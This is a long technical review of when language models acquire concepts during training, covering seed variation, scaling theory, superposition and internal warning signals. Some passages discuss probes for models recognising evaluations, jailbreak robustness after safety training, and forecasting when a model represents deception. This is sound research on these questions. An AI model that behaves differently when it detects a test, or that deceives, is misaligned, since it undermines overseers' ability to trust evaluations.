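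Measures of how simple a model's internal activity or gradients are did not reliably predict success. Their average correlations with success ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 when the researchers chose the best layer for each measure, but random numbers chosen the same way reached 0.4.

### Lasting features, changing use

These swings seem to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that most features in Pythia last once they have formed, but persistence is hard to measure. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026) trained separate dictionaries on seven Pythia checkpoints and matched entries that responded to the same text. In Pythia-160M, 43% of features in the most broadly active quarter at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with only 0.6% in the most narrowly active quarter.

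The second figure is probably weak evidence about the model. To count as surviving from step 1,000 to the end, a feature had to be matched five times in a row. If only 30% of features were matched each time, the rate Paulo and Belrose found for two dictionaries trained on the same finished model, just 0.2% would survive even if the model never changed. The actual mismatch rate here is unknown, but mismatches could account for most of the apparent loss of narrow features. The broad features' survival corresponds to a match rate of about 84% each time.

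Stecher and colleagues also found that the text the most persistent features respond to becomes stable early in training, while the features' directions keep changing. Replacing the final directions of 51 such features in Pythia-160M with their directions from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features. A feature can therefore keep responding to the same text while its effect on the rest of the network changes.

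A model's representations can last while its behaviour is unstable if it keeps a concept but doesn't always use it. The flipped-label test gives some evidence for this. A model that ignored sentiment would score about 50%, so a score well below that means the model still distinguishes good reviews from bad ones and is using the usual labels. When the labels weren't flipped, the models scored 80–100% throughout pretraining.

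Arithmetic is less clear, because a model that answers 4 to "68 − 60" may never have computed 8. Researchers could check this at the three checkpoints where OLMo 3 32B scored 81%, 0% and 81.7%. At each one, they would train a probe to read the answers to ordinary subtractions, then apply it to the prompts with successive answers. If the probe works equally well at all three, the right answer is still decodable when the model gets everything wrong. Steering towards that answer would then show whether the model can still use it. He and colleagues' method of swapping readouts between checkpoints could show whether the failure comes from the final matrix. If the probe also fails where the model does, the problem is in the computation and not just in how the model uses its result. No published study appears to have done this.

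### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A random seed sets a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty runs of small Pythia models, ten seeds for each of five sizes. Probes for seven properties of text, including sentiment and topic, improved at similar times in nearly every run. Only two runs were clear outliers. Both models had 410 million weights, and their loss jumped suddenly.

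The models' answers to multiple-choice questions were less alike. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular options, two models with that kappa would choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Models in which a concept becomes decodable at similar points in training can therefore still behave differently.

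*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of training runs with different seeds became more alike until about step 256, as all the runs learned how common each token is. The predictions then became less alike until about step 2,000, the period in which most features begin to form. After that they slowly became more alike again, except in the smallest models. Predictions of rare words ended up less alike than before training.

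A model's loss also doesn't show whether the model has learned a concept in a form that generalises. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) trained 278 small transformers on facts about 5,175 cities, including distances between them but no coordinates. It then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, but the test mixed the two groups. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, yet accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%.

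To test whether the representation was responsible, Yang and Park gave models the cities' true coordinates, which raised accuracy from 17% to 90%. Shuffled coordinates had no effect. They also trained two poor runs to copy a good run's activity, which raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. When the poor runs copied the good run's predictions instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%. In Pythia-160M, copying activity from a better seed raised accuracy from 22% to 40% on two-step questions about invented people. A control that only kept the model close to its own earlier activity reached 26%.

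*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had already reported that BERT models with similar test scores could generalise very differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), some image models learned a general rule for whether two shapes were the same, while others with the same starting weights, trained on the same images in a different order, did much worse on new kinds of shape. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs on some synthetic tasks split into successes and failures, so a sudden change in one run may not be typical.

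Post-training doesn't remove the differences between pretraining runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models after identical safety training. Their refusal rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 when the models came from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 when their pretraining seeds differed.

Comparing seeds could also help test the explanation for mode-hopping. If recent data determines when a model falls back on shallow patterns, two runs with the same data order but different starting weights should fall back after the same number of tokens. The city experiments suggest that data order alone may not determine the timing. When Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten runs, neither factor alone predicted how well a run would generalise.

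## What changes with model size, and whether small models predict large ones

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers would like to use small models to predict what a large one will be able to do. Average loss is fairly easy to predict because it falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Particular skills and concepts are much harder to predict. Theory gives good reasons to expect larger models to learn rarer things, but the few direct measurements of concepts across model sizes are unreliable, and no one appears to have successfully forecast when a larger model would come to represent a concept.

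### Common skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some of these help with far more text than others, and a model with limited capacity learns the most useful ones first. Suppose the $k$th most useful skill matters for a share

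$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

of all predictions, and every skill takes up the same number of weights. A model with ten times as many weights then learns ten times as many skills. Adding up the shares of the skills it still lacks gives its excess loss:

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $L_\infty$ is the loss of a model that has every skill. Many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve.

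Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 parity tasks with $\alpha = 0.4$, which makes the tenth most common task about 25 times rarer than the most common. As the hidden layer grew from 10 to 500 units, the average loss fell smoothly, while individual tasks went from unlearned to learned at particular sizes.

Language may not divide so neatly into separate skills. Across most of the Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so a tenfold increase in size cut it by about 17%. For a few tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it fell gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several skills at once. That explanation could fit almost any curve, and they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler one. The sharp drops could also be noise, because they had only one run for each size.

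They also tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how training on each would change the smallest model's weights. In one group, the tokens continued number sequences. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the predicted 1.08. That is compatible with any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44, so a tenfold increase in size might remove anywhere from 9% to 64% of the excess loss.

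### A version with exact solutions

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out when each skill should arrive. Theirs is the linear model with built-in parity tasks that, once calibrated on one task, predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would learn five. Each skill follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network, at a speed proportional to its frequency $p_k$. Nam and colleagues made similar predictions for the amount of data, where a task needed about 800 examples, and for size, where it needed about four hidden units. With the task frequencies in their experiment, these values imply the following requirements:

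| Task | Share of examples | Time to learn (first task = 1) | Size of dataset | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 13 | 17,700 | 20 |

The networks learned the tasks at roughly the predicted times and dataset sizes, though each took longer than predicted to finish. Predictions about network size were less reliable, because a small network sometimes used its few units on a rare task and missed a more common one. So even on data built to fit the theory, one small network is a poor guide to what networks of that size can learn.

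### Scaling laws from the statistics of text

There is also some doubt about whether the frequency of skills determines how fast the loss falls. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) assigned power-law frequencies to some rules of the random hierarchy language. When networks classified texts, their errors eventually fell with the exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which the quantization model also predicts for scaling with data. When they predicted the next token, the frequencies changed the details of the curve but not its overall rate, which depended only on the hierarchy.

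Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the rate from two measurable properties of real text: how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and how much each extra bit of context reduces uncertainty about the next token. In outline, if correlations fall with distance $t$ as $t^{-\beta}$, the context a model can use grows with the amount of text $P$ as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$, the same kind of relation that Cagnetta and Wyart found in Shakespeare's plays. If the remaining uncertainty falls as $t^{-\gamma}$, the excess loss should fall as

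$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched results from GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia text. It describes how average loss changes with the amount of training data, not with the number of weights, and it does not predict which concepts a model will have.

### Missing concepts or blurred ones

The quantization model assumes that a small network lacks rare skills entirely. The network might instead have nearly all of them in a less precise form, because a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

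Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how far it can go. If a layer stores $m$ features and at most $k$ are active at once, a width of order

$$k^2\log m$$

is enough for a linear probe to read every feature, and they proved that nearly that much is necessary. Squaring the total number of features only doubles this width, but doubling the number active at once quadruples it. Each active feature interferes slightly with the probes for all the others, so when more are active, each has to interfere less. Even a narrow model could therefore store a vast number of concepts, as long as a given text involves few of them.

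*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) studied both possibilities in a toy model. With weak superposition, the network has no direction for the rarer features, and its loss equals the total frequency of those features, much as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from interference between features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that widening a toy network moves it continuously from representing some features to representing all of them.

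Liu and colleagues argue that with strong superposition, the loss falls in inverse proportion to width (an exponent of 1). They measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open language models, which suggests that small models have blurred concepts rather than missing ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these measurements treat each token as a feature and cover only the model's output matrix, so they don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

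If small models lack a rare concept, a probe for it should start working at some particular model size, whereas if they have a blurred version of it, the probe's score should improve gradually as models get larger.

### Academic subjects in ten Pythia models

Sawmya and colleagues found the sharpest threshold in the literature when they applied their dictionary for academic subjects to ten fully trained Pythia models. Fewer than 5% of the labelled entries were active in models with up to 160 million weights, compared with about 95% at 410 million. Most subjects showed a sharp increase at this size, although business needed more than a billion weights. They suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for these concepts.

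A poor match between the models is a more likely explanation. The dictionary came from the model with 12 billion weights, so the researchers had to rotate each smaller model's activity to fit it. One measure of this fit, which compares the angles between questions, was only 0.34 for the smallest model and improved sharply from 410 million weights onward, just where the concepts seemed to appear. Because only one dictionary entry could be active per question, a gradual change could also look sudden. Probes trained by He and colleagues could recognise all 35 of their word categories in Pythia-160M, so that model doesn't lack general concepts.

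*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found a more gradual change. It compared how training on a text and training on its translation would change a model's weights. In weaker models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English texts, because the changes depended mainly on the text's language. In more capable models, they were clearly more alike. Larger models also reached a given level of similarity in fewer training steps. This is good evidence that larger models respond more to meaning and less to wording, but it doesn't isolate any one concept.

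### Does recognition of tests grow with size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report a scaling law for how well models' internal representations distinguish tests from ordinary use, which matters for safety. In models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, they used 203 contrasting prompts to calculate a direction in each layer's activations, then measured how well it separated test prompts from ordinary ones among 400 other questions. Their score, the distance of the AUC from 0.5 at the best layer, rose with model size, apparently as a power law. They conclude that this makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

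That conclusion goes too far, because recognising a test isn't deception and the study didn't use smaller models to predict a larger one. The score also rates a probe that is consistently wrong as highly as one that is consistently right. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because earlier work suggested that they had been trained on some benchmarks.

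In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added the Qwen models back and tested more sizes within each family. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. The table gives the best AUC for each model.

| Family | AUC by number of weights |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 0.71, 1.5B: 0.79, 3B: 0.79, 7B: 0.69, 14B: 0.75, 32B: 0.73 |
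| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.76, 9B: 0.66, 27B: 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 0.87, 3B: 0.69 |

With 400 questions, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the smaller differences could be chance. The fall in Gemma is too large to be chance, and one of the smallest models has the highest score.

Manek also found that the best layer moved from the end of the network in small Qwen and Gemma models towards the beginning in large ones, and suggests that large models may represent the distinction more abstractly. The Qwen 14B result suggests a more mundane explanation. That model's best layer was the first of 48, and Manek measured activity at each layer's input, which for the first layer is just a stored vector for each token. The direction came from the answer letters, such as "A" and "B", so at that layer it can only reflect a difference between the letters' vectors. An AUC of 0.75 from such a direction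 is poor evidence that the model recognises tests, and it casts doubt on the other scores obtained by choosing the best layer.

When models are asked directly whether a conversation came from a test, their answers improve only weakly with size. Among the 37 models that Nayan and colleagues studied, the AUC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning mattered more, and its largest effect matched the gain the trend would give for about 270 times as many weights. Size predicts even less well whether models mention tests unprompted. The largest of the six models that Heidari and colleagues compared has 49 billion weights and showed any sign of this in only 0.17% of its answers, while OLMo 3 32B did in 6.1%.

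A better comparison across model sizes would use probes that can't rely on a prompt's format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* comes close with a probe trained on a balanced mixture of formats, which mislabelled only 7.2% of ordinary requests rewritten to look like benchmark questions. No study appears to have applied such a probe to a range of model sizes.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

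The debate about sudden abilities began with outputs. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from the metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token to the power of ten:

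| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily on each token will seem to acquire the ability quite suddenly.

This is clearly right about such metrics, but it doesn't show that every improvement is gradual. Nam and colleagues measured the strength of each skill on a continuous scale, and their networks still learned the skills one after another. Even so, growth along an S-shaped curve can be fairly gradual. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, it takes almost as long to climb from 10% to 90% as it took to reach 10%. In language models, the evidence for jumps on continuous measures includes the few tokens whose loss dropped at one model size, but more runs are needed to rule out noise. Differences between random seeds can also make one run jump where another doesn't.

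A jump in the score for whole answers can matter in practice. A ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so a model that gets each digit right 99% of the time is far more useful than one at 90%. Accuracy per token is better for forecasting, though, because it starts to rise while the score for whole answers is still close to zero.

### Forecasting a larger model

One approach predicts abilities from pretraining loss instead of model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a task if they had the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, models performed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when scored on a continuous metric. Developers can predict loss fairly well, so once they know the threshold, they can estimate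 whether a planned model will cross it. But they learn the threshold only after some model has crossed it, and losses are comparable only between models trained on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to use small models to predict how large a model must be to perform better than chance on a task. Fine-tuning on the task lets a smaller model beat chance, and more fine-tuning data lets even smaller models do so. They varied the amount of data and used the results to estimate the size needed without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks they could, in some cases, predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would beat chance.

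Even forecasts of loss can go wrong. Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on text that contained repeated documents. The smaller models' losses followed the usual curve, but the larger ones did increasingly worse than it predicted. Exact repeats stood in for texts that share a meaning but differ in wording, which only a capable model would treat as repetition. For $n$ documents that express $K$ distinct meanings equally often, Kazdan and colleagues estimate that the training is worth

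$$\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent documents, where $\rho$ measures how far the model responds to meaning. With ten million documents and one million meanings, that is 9.1 million for a model with $\rho = 0.01$ but only 1.7 million for one with $\rho = 0.5$. A change in how the larger model represents text can therefore spoil a prediction based on smaller ones.

| Forecast | What it predicts | How far the test went | Result |
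|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Skill strength in a toy task | To a skill 13 times rarer than the first | Close for time and data, variable for size |
| Snell and colleagues | Benchmark scores above chance | Up to 4 times the computation | Accurate in some cases |
| Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) | Rate at which loss falls with data | Two collections of text | Close match |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Loss with repeated text | 34 to 344 million weights | Small models alone gave too low a loss |
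| Chaudhary and colleagues | Probe score for recognising tests | No larger model held back | Later measurements disagree |

Only the last of these concerns a representation. The others predict a loss, a benchmark score or, in the toy task, how closely the output matches a known function. Manek's figures allow a rough test of what Chaudhary and colleagues proposed. A straight line through the AUCs of the three smallest Qwen models, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts 0.84 at 7 billion weights and 0.92 at 32 billion, but the measured values were 0.69 and 0.73. A fairer test would choose the layer in advance, balance the format of the prompts, and record the prediction before probing the larger model.

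## Internal signals that come before a change in behaviour

Small models are a poor guide to when a larger one will form a concept, so some researchers look for early signs within the larger model's training run. A network can build up an ability internally for a long time before its behaviour shows it, and this clearly happens in toy tasks. Researchers have also used an internal signal to predict in advance when a network would learn one simple skill, continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. Nobody appears to have done this for truth, deception or any other concept that matters for safety.

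### What counts as a warning

For a signal to be useful as a warning, researchers have to choose it and its threshold before the run starts. They also have to state the lead time, which is how long after the signal crosses the threshold the behaviour should appear, and know how often the signal crosses it in runs where the behaviour never appears.

A prediction that a model will eventually learn something can never be proved wrong unless it states a lead time. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about warnings of tipping points in general, and adds that the right response depends on how much harm false alarms and missed events do. False alarms matter most when the event is rare. Suppose one training run in 20 develops a dangerous ability, and a signal appears in 90% of those runs but also in 5% of the others. In 1,000 runs, it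 would give about 45 correct alarms and 48 false ones.

The easiest mistake is to choose the signal after seeing the results. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes a measure that seemed to give 34,200 training steps of warning. It failed on new runs, where the rules were fixed in advance, partly because it had mostly been detecting which runs used an altered training procedure.

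### Progress behind a flat score

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parity tasks, in which the answer is the product of $k$ out of $n$ input values, each +1 or −1. With $n=50$ and $k=3$, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and knowing two of the right inputs predicts the answer no better than knowing none. Accuracy stays near 50% for most of training and then rises sharply.

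In a million runs, none finished much sooner than usual. This is evidence against random search, which the process resembles, because a random search would sometimes succeed early by chance. Networks with the same starting weights also took similar times, even when they were trained on different examples.

An idealised network shows what is happening. It divides the inputs into $k$ blocks, each containing one relevant input, adds up each block with adjustable weights, and multiplies the sums. If all weights start at 1, the average gradient changes only the weights on the relevant inputs. Each of these has the same value $v$, which follows

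$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}$$

For $k=3$ the solution is $v = 1/(1-t)$. With 100 inputs per block, the other 99 act as noise of size $\sqrt{99}$, and the accuracy is approximately

$$\frac12 + \frac12\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{v}{\sqrt{99}}\right)-1\right)^3$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Time | Weight on each relevant input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
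| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |

The weight has grown fivefold by the time accuracy has risen by three points. Barak and colleagues call a quantity like this a progress measure, meaning a number computed from the network's weights that predicts how long the network will take to succeed. In ordinary networks they used the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which can be calculated without knowing the answer. This measure rose during the plateau and looked different when the labels were random.

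This measure was derived from theory rather than picked out of finished networks, which is a strength. But it has no alarm threshold or reported lead times, and training on random labels is only one kind of run in which nothing is learned. A large weight change also shows only that the network is learning something, not what.

### A circuit that forms before it is useful

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The model trained on 30% of all pairs and soon memorised them, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

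By taking the finished network apart, Nanda and colleagues found that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Its score for a possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ is roughly a weighted sum of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

over five frequencies $k$. Each cosine is largest at the right answer, but for any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998 of the maximum. Those near misses differ between frequencies, so adding the five cosines makes the right answer stand out.

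They then went back and calculated two measures across training. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, which shows how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs, which shows how much it still relies on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
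| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network therefore developed the general method over about 8,000 epochs while its performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. That performance improved only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

Neither measure could have served as a warning during that run, because both use frequencies that the researchers identified in the finished network, and another run might produce different ones. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no theory of how far a measure must move before behaviour changes.

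Measuring the total size of the weights requires no such knowledge, and this total fell smoothly while the circuit formed. Howe tested it as a warning sign of grokking in networks trained on handwritten digits. It gave advance warning in ordinary runs, but the median warning time fell to zero when the training procedure held the weights at a fixed size. In those fixed-size runs, a probe for the content of the task still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but such probes were prone to false alarms in runs that only looked as if they were about to generalise.

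### The local learning coefficient

A more general approach measures how tightly the data constrain a network's weights. If a network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, has loss $u^2+v^2$, changing either weight from zero while the other stays at zero raises the loss. If its loss is $(u+v)^2$, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The second network is simpler in the sense that the data determine only the sum of its weights.

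The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ turns this into a number. Among weight settings near the trained one, the volume with a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The first network has $\lambda=1$ and the second has $\lambda=1/2$. Each direction that the data fix in the usual way adds a half, and a free direction adds nothing.

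The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many equivalent settings. In Bayesian learning from $n$ examples, the preferred solution approximately minimises

$$nL + \lambda\log n$$

where $L$ is its loss. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a coefficient 5 higher. The simple one is better up to about 4,200 examples, and then the complex one takes over abruptly. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, so for neural networks this is an analogy and not a proof that training proceeds in stages.

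Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in the training of a language model with three million weights. At each checkpoint they made small random changes to the weights and averaged the rise in loss to estimate the local learning coefficient. Plateaus in the coefficient's curve divided training into five stages, most of which the loss curve didn't show.

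| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads that continue repeated patterns formed |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The match suggests that the stages are real, and other random seeds gave similar divisions. But the coefficient changed at the same time as the model's structure and behaviour, not before. A plateau can be recognised only after it ends, and it doesn't show what the model will learn next. Hoogland and colleagues needed separate, hand-made measures to find that out. The coefficient fell during the third stage, which current theories of training don't explain.

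The heads that would later continue repeated patterns began to work together during the second stage, before this was visible in the outputs or attention patterns. The researchers knew which heads to examine because they had already seen what those heads later did. Barez and colleagues likewise describe the evidence for the coefficient as retrospective, with no successful predictions made in advance.

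### Larger language models

Later work has mostly used these methods to describe what a model has learned. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applied a related tool, susceptibilities, to the same small model. Susceptibilities link patterns in the data to structure in the network. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed 780,000 of them for Pythia-14M and found clusters for things like sentence openings, mathematics and code. Barez and colleagues describe a version of the coefficient for single attention heads. They used it to find a previously unknown circuit for common word sequences, though so far only in toy models.

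Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made the most careful test in a larger model. They followed Pythia-1B through all 154 checkpoints on a task that requires closing nested brackets. For each of the model's 144 components, they measured how steeply the loss rises when its weights change, which is the main ingredient of the coefficient, and compared this with how much removing the component changed the model's predictions.

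Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's steepness and changes in the effect of removing it had a median correlation of 0.51. Using the effect of removing a typical component instead gave 0.50, so most of the agreement is a trend that the whole model shares. Because the correlations compare changes over the same interval, they also don't test whether either measure changes first.

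Ji and colleagues found a problem with earlier estimates in large models too. The usual method shifts each weight at random by several times its normal size. This changes the model's predictions, so the estimate may be a poor measure of the region immediately around the trained model's weights.

### A forecast scored on false alarms

Howe's strongest results concern induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence as it went the first time. Induction normally requires two attention heads. The first adds information about the previous token to each token, and a later one uses this to find what followed the current token last time. The first head is useful for induction before the second has formed, so its appearance might signal that induction will soon emerge.

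Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, on an artificial language with many repeats. An alarm triggered when the first head's score reached 0.10, and induction counted as learned once it lowered the loss on repeated text by 2 nats. The models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm. The step at which the alarm triggered and the step at which induction was learned had a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, even with the best possible threshold chosen afterwards.

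To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, ten because their training text contained no repeats and five because they had only one layer. None triggered the alarm, but with so few models, this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 18%.

With the rule fixed, Howe tried it on 20 new runs, half with a wider network and fewer repeats and half with a different artificial language. Induction arrived within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of them. Changing the learning rate or batch size broke the fixed lead of 975 steps, but across 80 runs the alarm came about 84% of the way to induction. A revised rule,

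$$t_{\text{induction}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

then succeeded in all five runs of another test.

The rule also has a serious weakness, which Howe deliberately tested for. In a language where knowing the previous token helps for other reasons, the first head formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, so the rule gave a false alarm for every one. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's output removed these false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps, but the warning was then no longer purely internal.

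Public checkpoints are consistent with the order, but they are too far apart to test a rule that predicts a gap of 19%. In five Pythia models, the first head was already present at about step 512, and induction had appeared by step 1,000, the next checkpoint. Induction appeared earlier than most of the induction features that a crosscoder found in Pythia-6.9B, so the basic skill probably comes before many of its uses. In OLMo 2, the first head was present after a billion tokens, when the model still couldn't copy, but the next checkpoint Howe examined was at 21 billion.

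### Signals that lead, coincide or lag

For other abilities and concepts, the order of signal and behaviour varies:

| What the model learns | Internal signal | Behaviour | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Circuit forms from epoch 1,400 | Improves from epoch 9,400 | Leads |
| Induction in small transformers | First head forms | About 975 steps later | Leads |
| Subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M | Probe improves around step 297 | Around step 1,414 | Leads |
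| Drawing small blue circles | Steering works from step 6,000 | From step 8,000, or never | Leads |
| Truth in a one-layer transformer | Probe works at about 7,500 batches | About the same time | Coincides |
| Anger in CrystalCoder | Steering works at 68% of training | Earlier | Lags |

Agreement looks the most promising of the language concepts, but researchers only measured in hindsight how far its signal came before the behaviour, and they didn't count false alarms. False alarms could be common, because a network often contains information that it doesn't use well. Ji and colleagues could read the number of open brackets from Pythia-1B's random starting weights, with an $R^2$ of 0.864, so an alarm based on that probe would have gone off before training began. On a version of the task with four kinds of bracket, the fully trained model still predicted the right closing bracket only 59.5%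 of the time. The blue circles have a similar problem, since in some runs ordinary requests for them never worked.

In the truth experiments, a model could memorise facts without ever learning to separate true from false. This happened in the fully trained models that Ravfogel and colleagues gave only true texts, so memorisation, the obvious candidate for an earlier signal, would have given a false alarm there. A probe's accuracy can also fall temporarily. In a one-layer model trained on real sentences, it rose early, dipped and rose again, so an alarm triggered by the first rise could have gone off too soon.

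She and colleagues suggest that sudden changes in the direction for anger, and in how strongly each layer's activity follows it, could be early signs that steering is about to work, though they call these cues rough and empirical. The cues concern steering rather than angry writing, which came first. The character directions in OLMo 3 can't give early warning of a trait either, because researchers extracted them from text in which the model already showed it.

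An internal signal is most convincing as a warning when it appears before the behaviour and there is evidence that it causes the behaviour. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and others in which language models suddenly developed internal structure for syntax and then improved at grammar. By changing when the structure formed, the experimenters confirmed that it caused the improvement. A causal signal like this is less likely to fail when developers change the training procedure. In grokking, the size of the weights failed as a signal after such a change.

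### Dating a concept from its training data

In principle, researchers could calculate from the data when a network will learn a concept, without measuring an internal signal. In a deep linear network, a mode of strength $s$ takes a time proportional to $\ln(s/\varepsilon)/s$ to learn, where $\varepsilon$ is its starting strength. If researchers knew when the network learned one concept, they could use that time to fix the constant of proportionality and calculate when it would learn the others.

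For example, suppose a model learns a concept of strength 10 at step 500, and deception has a strength of 0.5. The formula gives about step 5,700 for deception with $\varepsilon=0.01$, and step 7,400 with $\varepsilon=0.0001$. If deception's true strength were 0.25, the estimate for $\varepsilon=0.01$ would move to step 9,300. So even if the theory applied exactly, the forecast would need a good estimate of the concept's strength.

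Getting one for deception would be hard. Researchers would need a large sample of the training text with lies marked, including lies that no nearby word reveals, and would have to measure how each lie affects later text. Deception would also have to form its own mode, which even a familiar concept may not do in real text. Transformers also don't meet the theory's assumptions.

Even a correct date would be the date when the model comes to represent deception, not when it starts to deceive.

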